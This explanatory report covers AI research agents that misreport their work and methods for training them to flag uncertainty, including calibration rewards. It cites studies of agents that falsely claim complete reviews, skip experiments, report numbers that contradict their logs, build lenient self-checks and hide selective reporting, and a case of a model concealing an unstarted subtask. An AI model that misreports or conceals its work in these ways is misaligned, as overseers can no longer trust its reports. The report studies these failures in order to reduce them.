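# Training AI systems to flag uncertainty and weak points in their own research

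## What a flag is and what it must do to reduce harm

An AI research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools, so it can search the literature, write code, run experiments and write up the results with little human help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already delegates a growing share of its AI development to AI systems, according to its *When AI builds itself*. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents that outperform human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had similar agents work on ten known failings of language models, including deception and hiding uncertainty. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, proposed one of its own, described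 it in a short paper, trained a small model for about thirty minutes and received a score from a separate evaluator.

AI agents' reports often make their work look sounder or more complete than it is. One proposed remedy is to train agents to produce flags. A flag is any statement in an AI's output that indicates where the work may be wrong, incomplete or untested.

### Errors that nobody intends

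Misleading research does the most damage when a serious decision rests on it, such as whether to release a new AI system. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a leading plan for making very powerful AI safe, in which each generation of agents researches and tests the next. Every round ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this assessment could be compelling but badly wrong even if the agents have no hidden aim and don't sabotage the research. The agents could make errors that neither they nor the reviewers notice, and a developer could then release a dangerous model in the belief that the evidence showed it was safe.

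The argument depends on a distinction between kinds of task. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task lacks them, although people may still judge the result well. For example, nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though few could write down the criteria. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest is plausibly hard to supervise, since a test with a hidden defect can give a reassuring result just as readily as a good test can.

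Most sciences survive bad judgement because later work corrects it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light, until experiments and a better theory led them to drop it. In safety research, the correction may come too late, because the developer could already have released the model.

### Why reviewers miss errors in AI-written research

Peer review misses many errors even in human work. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal gave 607 reviewers reports of clinical trials with nine major errors deliberately added. The reviewers found an average of 2.6. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that in controlled trials, reviewers usually caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and that training them helped little.

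Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse with AI-written research, and the most important is how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning (RL), a grader, which may be a person, program or model, gives each output a numerical reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. Suppose a grader of research papers marks down any paper with a visible gap but overlooks a certain statistical slip. Training then discourages the gaps but not the slip. After enough rounds, even without any intention to deceive, most of the remaining errors are ones the grader cannot see, and later reviewers who share the grader's blind spots will miss them too.

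Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, and that reviewers used to human errors would not think to look for. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. Human readers may be unable to follow some future arguments, and errors may recur across many papers because the agents share weights and training data.

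Agents can also produce more research than people can check. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of commercially available agents a field of research and told them to make progress. Within the first day of one run, the agents had written more notes than the two researchers could read in a week, and the researchers estimated that a full review of the output would take months. Chen and colleagues likewise found that their agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them.

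A reviewer of AI work also has less evidence beyond the text itself. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. With a human colleague, the reviewer often has good evidence about the process, because there is reason to think the person was trying to get the answer right. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so the reviewer has to rely more on the output.

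An audit by Luo and colleagues, summarised in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), shows how much the process matters. Auditors looked for hidden flaws of method in AI-written papers, using a balanced set of cases where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. They were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript and 81.5% with the workflow records. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of nine research agents, suggests one reason for the difference. Most of the unsupported numbers in the agents' papers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. Such a number looks right in the paper and even turns up in a search of the agent's files.

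None of this establishes that AI-written research contains more errors than human research once humans have reviewed it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it could, but they do not measure it. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part of their output that they had checked, and a computer had verified some of the proofs step by step. Carlsmith expects people to evaluate much empirical safety research about as well as they evaluate ordinary science. Public scrutiny can also be quick. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model in October 2026 and withdrew three within a day, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and the other two depended on it. The worry is therefore strongest for conclusions, such as a claim that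 a new model is honest, that no program can check and that somebody will act on before anyone has tried to build on them.

### Reliable work and honest reports about it

Since early 2025, some AI safety researchers have argued that the field should work directly on making AI output more reliable. They think convincing but wrong answers from early powerful systems may be more likely than sabotage to cause disaster. They want systems that correct their mistakes instead of defending them and that recognise the limits of their own knowledge. On this view, if a developer asks whether a safety method works, a system that answers "I don't know" does far less harm than one that offers a convincing solution that doesn't work.

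Critics reply that reliability is hard to separate from capability. A system that understands a difficult subject well enough not to mislead its users is also better at building its own successor, and a developer determined to go ahead will find other reasons for confidence. Supporters of the proposal mostly accept that reliability and capability are hard to separate. They answer that companies are racing ahead anyway and should do so with tools that lead them into fewer mistakes. The main disagreement is whether better judgement in AI systems would prevent more errors than the added speed would cause.

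Flagging errors is a more modest aim than removing them, because a flag leaves the error in the work and changes only what the reader knows about it. An agent could in principle give useful warnings about a problem it cannot solve, just as a surveyor can report that a wall is unsound without knowing how to repair it.

### Four kinds of flag

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a new test of honesty. The agent writes 400 questions that give a model some reason to answer falsely and tries them on one new model. It finds 8 false answers, and its paper concludes that the test measures honesty and that the model is honest. Four different flags could accompany this paper.

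The agent might state a probability, say 60%, that the main claim holds. The probability is meaningful only if the claim could clearly turn out true or false. One such claim is that a second team, using its own questions, will also find that fewer than 5% of the answers are false. A single outcome cannot show that 60% was the right figure, so judging the agent's probabilities requires many such statements and their outcomes.

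A list of suspected faults shows readers where in the work to look, so they can check for problems without waiting for the system to build a track record. For example, a system might flag that the wording of questions 50 to 90 may reveal that they belong to a test, or that the scoring program may count an evasive reply as an honest one.

The agent might also disclose work that it did not do. For example, the plan might call for testing three models and making a comparison with a model deliberately trained to lie, but the agent tests one model and skips the comparison. If the paper still presents the plan as complete, it contains an overclaim, which is a report of work or success that the agent's own record contradicts. Disclosure matters here because omissions are hard to detect from the paper alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology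 papers and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An agent that skipped a comparison has a record of what it ran, so it can disclose the omission in one sentence.

Finally, the paper could state its untested assumptions, which can exist even when the work has no errors and nothing in the plan was left out. The conclusion that the model is honest holds only if the model behaves in ordinary use as it does in tests, and nobody has checked that it does. Checking would take a new experiment, since rereading the code can't settle the question. For some assumptions about powerful systems, there may be no safe experiment to run.

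The same defect can lead to different kinds of flag. Suppose the agent stored its questions in a file whose name revealed that they were a test. If the agent noticed this, it could list the file name as a suspected fault. Otherwise, it could still write that the result assumes the model was unaware of the test, a broader statement that would help a careful reader look for the problem.

### Calibration and discrimination

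The usefulness of stated probabilities depends on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often its claims prove right, so about 60% of the claims to which it gives a 60% probability should be true. It discriminates well if its stated confidence is reliably higher for sound work than for flawed work, whatever its average confidence.

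A model can be calibrated without being able to distinguish sound papers from unsound ones. Suppose 30 of 100 papers are sound. A model that gives every paper a 30% chance of being sound is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help a reader decide which papers to trust. A second model gives 90% to 20 of the papers, of which 18 are sound, and 15% to the other 80, of which 12 are sound. It is also calibrated, because 18 is 90% of 20 and 12 is 15% of 80. A developer who can rely on only 20 papers would get 18 sound ones by choosing those the second model rated highest. With only the first model's figures, the developer would have to choose at random and would get 6 sound ones on average.

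A model can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. A third model might sort the papers exactly as the second does but give 99% to the better group and 95% to the worse one. A reader who took these figures at face value would be misled, because only 15% of the papers rated at 95% are sound. Anyone with a record of past outcomes could correct for this by reading 99% as 90% and 95% as 15%. No such correction would make the first model's ratings useful for ranking papers, because it gives them all the same figure. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration to a reviewer deciding what to check first.

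The same applies to flags in words. A limitations paragraph that appears in much the same form in every paper, good or bad, resembles the constant 30%. It is a performative flag if it makes the work look careful but gives no information about the work's real faults. Too much caution can also make that information harder to find. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two experts each reviewed a machine-learning paper by an agent and rejected it. One of them, David Africa, called the writing "heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring what was actually done".

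### Three conditions for reducing harm

A flag reduces harm only if the model can detect a fault in its research and reports it, and someone then acts on the report. Any one of these steps can fail even when the other two work.

A model cannot flag an error it has not detected. If an agent copies a figure from the wrong run and has no means of detecting the mix-up, better incentives for honesty will not lead it to disclose the error. Training can make detection worse on tasks that are hard to supervise, because a model trained on flawed human judgements may have learned to miss the same errors as its graders.

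An AI system can fail to report a fault even when it has the information to do so. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes agents that often skipped parts of large tasks and declared the tasks finished. When the user asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically replied at once that they had not. This is one person's experience with models that newer ones have replaced, and the question may have prompted the agents to check their work for the first time. Still, the pattern suggests that models leave some faults unreported that they could identify, and training for honest reports could reveal these faults more directly than others.

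A flag can also fail at the last step, which depends on the reader. Redwood Research describes limitations sections that mention a gap without making clear that the agent simply skipped part of the task. It also describes agents that, when an AI reviewer pointed out something missing, replied that it was a documented limitation and so didn't need fixing, which turned the flag into an excuse.

Because the steps follow one another, their losses compound. Imagine 100 serious faults in a body of research. If the agents detect 60, report half of those, and readers act properly on half of the reports, 15 faults are corrected. Training the agents to report everything they detected would raise that to 30. Of the remaining 70, 40 would go uncorrected because no agent detected them and 30 because readers didn't act properly on the reports. False alarms would reduce the number of corrections further,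 since each one takes time from a reviewer who already has too much to read. For the honesty test, acting on a flag means running the skipped comparison, rewriting the questions that revealed it was a test, or holding back the new model until someone has done so.

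## What agents' reports leave out

An agent's tools record which files it opened, which programs it ran and what results came back. In 2026 several research groups compared these records with the agents' reports. They found few invented results. Far more often, an agent had left files unread, skipped an experiment or copied a number from the wrong run, and its report didn't show it.

### Claims to have read everything

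In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a test that gives agents the tedious but feasible job of reading a folder of files and writing a one-page brief about it. Three of the five tasks involve code. Agents audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the security of a company's infrastructure (100 files) or decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). In the other two tasks, which involve text, agents check 240 mathematical proofs or turn 519 documents about a software team's outstanding work into a plan. The instructions asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review and put no pressure on it to mislead anyone.

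Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models worked in their makers' coding tools, and the four open-weight models worked in Claude Code. The largest folder would fill 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the proprietary models, so those agents had room to read every file.

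Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the output of the agent's tools included at least one line of text that occurs in no other file in the folder. This standard is generous, since a single line earns credit for a whole file. The agent also got credit for anything read by its subagents, the other agents to which it delegates parts of the job. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the agent's report and the list of untouched files, and decided whether the report disclosed the gap, left it unmentioned or claimed that the review was complete.

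Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of those runs the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it did not mention the gap, so 80.4% of the reports were misleading. In the remaining 152, the agent admitted that it had not covered everything. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models within a family did no better than weaker ones. All 36 of Opus 5's misleading reports, out of 61 incomplete runs, falsely claimed a complete review. Grok-4.6 made that claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in another 54.

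Of the 1,140 reports, 152 admitted a gap. Agents had touched every file in only 366 of the other 988, so a reader who has only the report learns little from the absence of a warning.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted 15 defects in the files, such as a billing program that stores full card numbers and a backup job that reports success while it fails. For each defect they listed every line that an agent would need to see in order to find it. The share of defects that agents missed varied with what they had read and reported:

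| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Files untouched, gap admitted | 152 | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Files untouched, gap not mentioned | 213 | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Files untouched, complete review claimed | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Agents that falsely claimed completeness missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The misses came mainly from unread text, not from the claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and only 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap missed defects at an even higher rate, partly because admissions were more common in the proof task, where the defects were harder to spot. But an admission gives the reader a reason to check the remaining files, which they would not have after a claim of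 completeness.

A model can miss a flaw in a passage it has read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, and in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. In those runs it reported that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one that wasn't. The model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given.

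Greater thoroughness reduced the number of misleading reports but did not make agents more candid about the gaps that remained. In another 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents. Requiring them raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, but their share of the incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. One possible reason is that the agent writing the report does not know what its subagents skipped. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card for Opus 5, the document describing its tests of the model, that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them.

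These rates come from demanding reviews, and agents may do better in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large folders with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Papers that do not match their records

An agent has many more chances to misdescribe its work in a research paper than in a one-page brief. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The resulting 15 problems cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents each attempted every problem with no time limit, and had the original paper, its code and its data. The instructions included rules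 of conduct, such as that every number in the new paper must trace to a log entry.

A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, compared each of the 135 papers with its code and logs. Only 21 met every condition on the integrity checklist. The other 114 failed, many in several ways. Of these, 90 had a mismatch between the paper and the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results.

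An agent can make a false claim without any apparent attempt to deceive. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments left out all four variants at one setting. The agent then built a completeness check from the launch program's list instead of its original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 papers by hand and found overly lenient self-checks in 58.

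The figure of 21 depends on a strict standard and on the choice of judge. A paper fails if it breaks a single condition, and some breaches are more serious than others. *Beyond fabrication*, which re-examines the same papers, lists some of the problems the judge flagged. One paper reported ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine, which may hardly matter. Another described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied, which changes what the result means. But relaxing the standard would help only some agents, because six of the nine produced no paper that met even 90% of the conditions.

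GPT-6 Astra, the judge, was also one of the nine agents, and its papers accounted for 11 of the 21 passes. To test how much the choice of judge mattered, *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, and the two agreed on 22 of the 30. Both found papers by OpenAI's agents the cleanest, so the ranking is more reliable than the pass rate, and it is less likely that GPT-6 Astra did well only because it was grading itself.

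Most of the unsupported numbers in these papers were real values taken from the wrong source. In the same re-examination, an annotator compared 256 numbers from 18 papers with the agents' files, and a second annotator independently labelled 48 of them. Some of the 256 were settings, not results. Among the results, 53 lacked support. Of these, 47 came from the wrong source and 6 had no source. After an adjustment for how the sample was drawn, values from the wrong source made up 81% of the unsupported numbers.

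In one paper, the score of 0.9992 reported for the agent's new method came from the baseline it was supposed to beat. In another, a reported average over three runs was the result of a single run. An overhead factor of 1.57 matched only a log entry recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Such mistakes look more like bad bookkeeping than invention, although their cause can't be determined from the files. A check that only searched the files for the number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported values, so an automatic checker in *Beyond fabrication* also compares the words around the number with the labels in the files.

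A report can mislead even when every number in it is right. *Beyond fabrication* recounts a 2026 case study called InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. They disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all, although their records show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the selection that broke the rules was removed. Readers could have discounted the result if the agents had stated how many runs were behind each figure.

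### Overstated success in everyday coding

OverclaimBench and *Into the Unknown* both use tasks that researchers designed to be hard. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) instead studied real conversations between software developers and agents. They compared 435 work reports from a random sample of sessions with the records that preceded each report. In 162 reports (37%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 57 reports contained three or more such claims.

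This rate is not comparable with the 80.4% from OverclaimBench, which covers only reviews that the agent had left incomplete. Yang and colleagues counted reports on both finished and unfinished work. They also defined error more broadly, to include, for example, an unsupported explanation of why a program had failed. They found no errors under this definition in most of the reports.

One study examined 339 claims that agents had conceded were wrong after a user objected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the change request that the user cared about had not been updated. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

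In both cases, the agents had passed real tests but claimed more than the tests showed. A researcher would make the same error by concluding that a model is honest because it gave few false answers to one set of questions. Checking every number in a report can miss this kind of overstatement, because the numbers are correct and only the conclusion is too broad.

After a user objected, resolving the problem took a median of three more user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent time. These figures are modest, but they cover only errors that someone noticed. Developers can often notice errors by running the program, while a reader of a research paper may have no such quick test.

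### Limitations sections that hide a decision

In an April 2026 Redwood Research post, which predates OverclaimBench, Ryan Greenblatt describes, from a user's perspective, agents that skip parts of large tasks and oversell the result. One task was a small research project to reproduce a published finding about language models and test some variations. The agent tended to skip the parts that were harder or that it was more likely to get wrong. Greenblatt suspects that training had rewarded this.

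A report's wording can hide a failure even when every statement in it is true. Greenblatt asked an agent to convert a program to a different way of running its tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. In its summary, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code.

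In the limitations sections that Greenblatt describes, agents likewise name a gap but not the decision behind it. The agent in the earlier example, which was supposed to test three models for honesty and tested one, might write in its paper that "the results cover a single model". That is true, but it reads like an ordinary choice of scope. It would be more useful for the agent to write that the plan called for three models and that it did not test the other two. Only then would the developer know that the job is unfinished and that somebody could still finish it.

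Greenblatt also found that agents almost never volunteered doubts about the quality of their work, even when they could identify a problem on request. In one project, an agent built a set of reasoning questions that gave away part of the answer. It displayed a neat sample without comment when asked to show some of the data, but named the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues. Requiring agents to declare their work complete was less effective than asking an open question. Greenblatt required agents to state that they had worked through an entire checklist before stopping, and they sometimes said so without having done it.

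Greenblatt notes that such failures are probably more common when agents run unsupervised at the limit of their abilities. Smyth and colleagues designed OverclaimBench partly to quantify what Greenblatt described. Its results, from newer models and more runs, support the central claim about overselling. The benchmark does not test how limitations sections present a gap.

### Agents that gave up attractive claims

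Some evidence points the other way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. Experts who had written the original papers rejected both results, but an inspection of the logs and code found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to reach a more compelling conclusion.

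The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them for negative results when the experiments failed. In one run, repeating the experiment on a second model briefly seemed to reverse the paper's negative finding, which could have made the paper more exciting, but the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. When the agents first submitted their drafts, they also listed what they would do with more time and reported that their own AI reviewer had rated the papers a "Weak Reject", a warning that a developer could have acted on without reading the papers.

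Being open about disappointing results did not prevent overstatement. Viet Nguyen, who graded one of the papers, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed. Both agents also cited the most lenient of their AI reviews as important context in their final reports.

The flags also did not lead to better research. When reviewers criticised the basic design, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but did not rethink the data or methods. Similarly, in 34 of the 64 records Lee and colleagues read, an agent recognised that it had not met a requirement and then documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution.

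The favourable finding can be reconciled with *Into the Unknown*, where the same model, Opus 4.8, wrote 15 papers and none passed the integrity check. The inspection of the six-day runs searched for misrepresentation that made a result look better, while the integrity checklist also catches careless mismatches that favour nobody, so an agent could pass the inspection and fail the checklist. The agents in the six-day runs also knew that reviewers would grade them and went through many rounds of criticism, either of which may have made them more careful. The six-day study had only two main runs, so it shows that agents can report unwelcome results honestly but not how often they do.

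### Whether reports are becoming more accurate

In April 2026 Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems described in the Redwood Research post would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using agents, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Greenblatt was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. The forecasts were for tasks about as hard to check as Greenblatt's own. Greenblatt thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can verify the answer.

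In the discussion of the Redwood Research post, an employee of an AI laboratory agreed that models mislead users about what they have accomplished on tasks that are hard to evaluate. After reading the post, the employee believed this was more common than they had thought, but also that Greenblatt's way of working brought it out more than most uses do. The employee argued that the behaviour comes from learned habits and not from a strategy. On this view, current models do not plan to cover up their mistakes and will generally admit them when a user asks directly, which makes the problem easier to detect and measure.

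Greenblatt largely agreed about the admissions but was less sure that deliberate concealment never happens, since it could happen too rarely for anyone to notice. Another participant pointed to a case that Anthropic had published. Its model Mythos Preview had never started a subtask, and when the user asked about the delay, the model invented technical details and discouraged further questions. The laboratory employee answered that early versions had, in rare cases, taken steps to conceal mistakes, but believed the final version no longer did.

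The disagreement affects how developers should obtain flags. A direct question after the work is done should reveal many omissions if they are mostly habits, but it may elicit another false statement if the model is actively protecting an earlier one.

Developers have begun to track the problem themselves. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misbehaviour found in coding work. Such scores should be read with care because, according to Greenblatt's post, misleading reports are most common on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and that limit moves as models improve. A company that tests each new model on the same tasks could therefore record steady progress while users, who now assign harder work, see much less.

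Independent results are mixed. OpenAI reported reducing false claims by an earlier model, o3, by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. *Into the Unknown* found that later models did better. Claude Opus 5 met 59.5% of the integrity conditions and had no paper that met them all, while Opus 5.5 met 90.4% and had four papers that met them all. GPT-5.6-Sol had six such papers and GPT-6 Astra had eleven. OverclaimBench did not include Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so it cannot show whether they are also more candid about work they have left undone. The instructions in *Into the Unknown* also spelled out the standards of honest reporting in advance, which people who give work to an agent do not always do.

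## Training a model to state how likely it is to be right

Some of the overselling in agents' reports may come from how developers score models. Most standard tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing, so a model does better on average by always guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. RL on questions with known answers usually relies on the same kind of score, so it directly trains models to guess.

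Ranking models by accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often they are wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three and a half times as many errors.

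### Charging for wrong answers

Developers can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining to answer earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, which is more than 0 only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To get a model to answer only when its probability of being right is above a threshold t, a developer can therefore set the penalty L at t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

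Exams for people have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that a model can guess when there is none and hold back when it is large. When they told both OpenAI models that errors carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower score on the original test had reflected its caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

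Stating the rule also changes which improvements look worth adopting. Kalai and colleagues had each of four leading models answer every SimpleQA question twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. With no rule stated, this method reduced GPT-5's errors but cut its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a one-point penalty, the same method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern.

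However, knowing the penalty for an error did not make the models good judges of their own answers. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so each would have done better by declining every question.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried training a model on stated confidence thresholds. They put a random threshold in the prompt for each training question and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. In preliminary runs the model learned to refuse more often, but its refusal rate barely changed with the threshold, and it refused too much even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They concluded that the changing thresholds made the reward too noisy to learn from. They had more success when the model stated a probability with every answer, which let readers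 choose their own threshold. A developer deciding whether to release a new system might then act only on claims above 90%, while a researcher looking for ideas to test might accept 30%.

### A reward that makes honesty the best policy

A stated probability is useful only if the model gains nothing by exaggerating it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) achieves this through a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer, a number between 0 and 1. It receives 1 point for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0.

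Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, its reward is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.6² = −0.36 when it is wrong, so its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 100%, its reward is 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward at a 60% chance |
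|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Let p be the chance that the answer is right and q the stated confidence. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. The expected reward is therefore p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)². Since (q − p)² is never negative, the expected reward is highest when the model states q = p, where it equals p².

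An honest model's average reward, p², rises with p, so the model still gains by finding a better answer. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16. In principle, training for honest confidence does not conflict with training for accuracy.

A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, instead of the square of that difference. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.48 on average if it stated 60%, but only 0.40 if it stated 100%. This penalty would train models to round every belief up to 100% or down to zero.

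Wu and colleagues derived the RLCR reward by averaging the threshold penalties over all possible readers. They first rescaled the scores so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and declining earns 2t − 1, which leaves the break-even point at t. The readers' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each reader sees an answer only if its stated confidence is at least as high as their threshold. A wrong answer stated with confidence q misleads a fraction q of the readers, which lowers the average score by q, while the readers who don't see it add q − q² to the average. The total is −q², as in RLCR, and the same calculation for a right answer gives 2q − q², which also matches. The Brier penalty can therefore be read as a penalty for misleading people who needed more certainty than the answer deserved.

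The point for correctness is as important as the penalty. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its confidence was perfectly calibrated. Without the point for correctness, an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 on average when the model states 60% confidence, while an answer certain to be wrong loses nothing when the model states 0%. Applying the Brier reward only to the part of the output that discusses and states the confidence prevented the collapse, but the resulting confidence was much less informative than RLCR's.

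### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. To create uncertainty, the researchers removed one of the two required paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. For each question, the model produced its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence level, in that order.

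The calibration test sorted answers into ten bands of stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, with bands that contain more answers counting for more. The discrimination score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test on HotpotQA used questions with both necessary paragraphs present. Six other question sets, on subjects such as mathematics, science and general knowledge, served as unfamiliar tasks.

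| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary RL with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

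The figures for ordinary RL are what one would expect from a model that claims near-certainty every time. A model that always stated 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.37 and a discrimination of 0.5. Nearly all of the ordinary RL model's stated confidences were in fact between 90% and 100%. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

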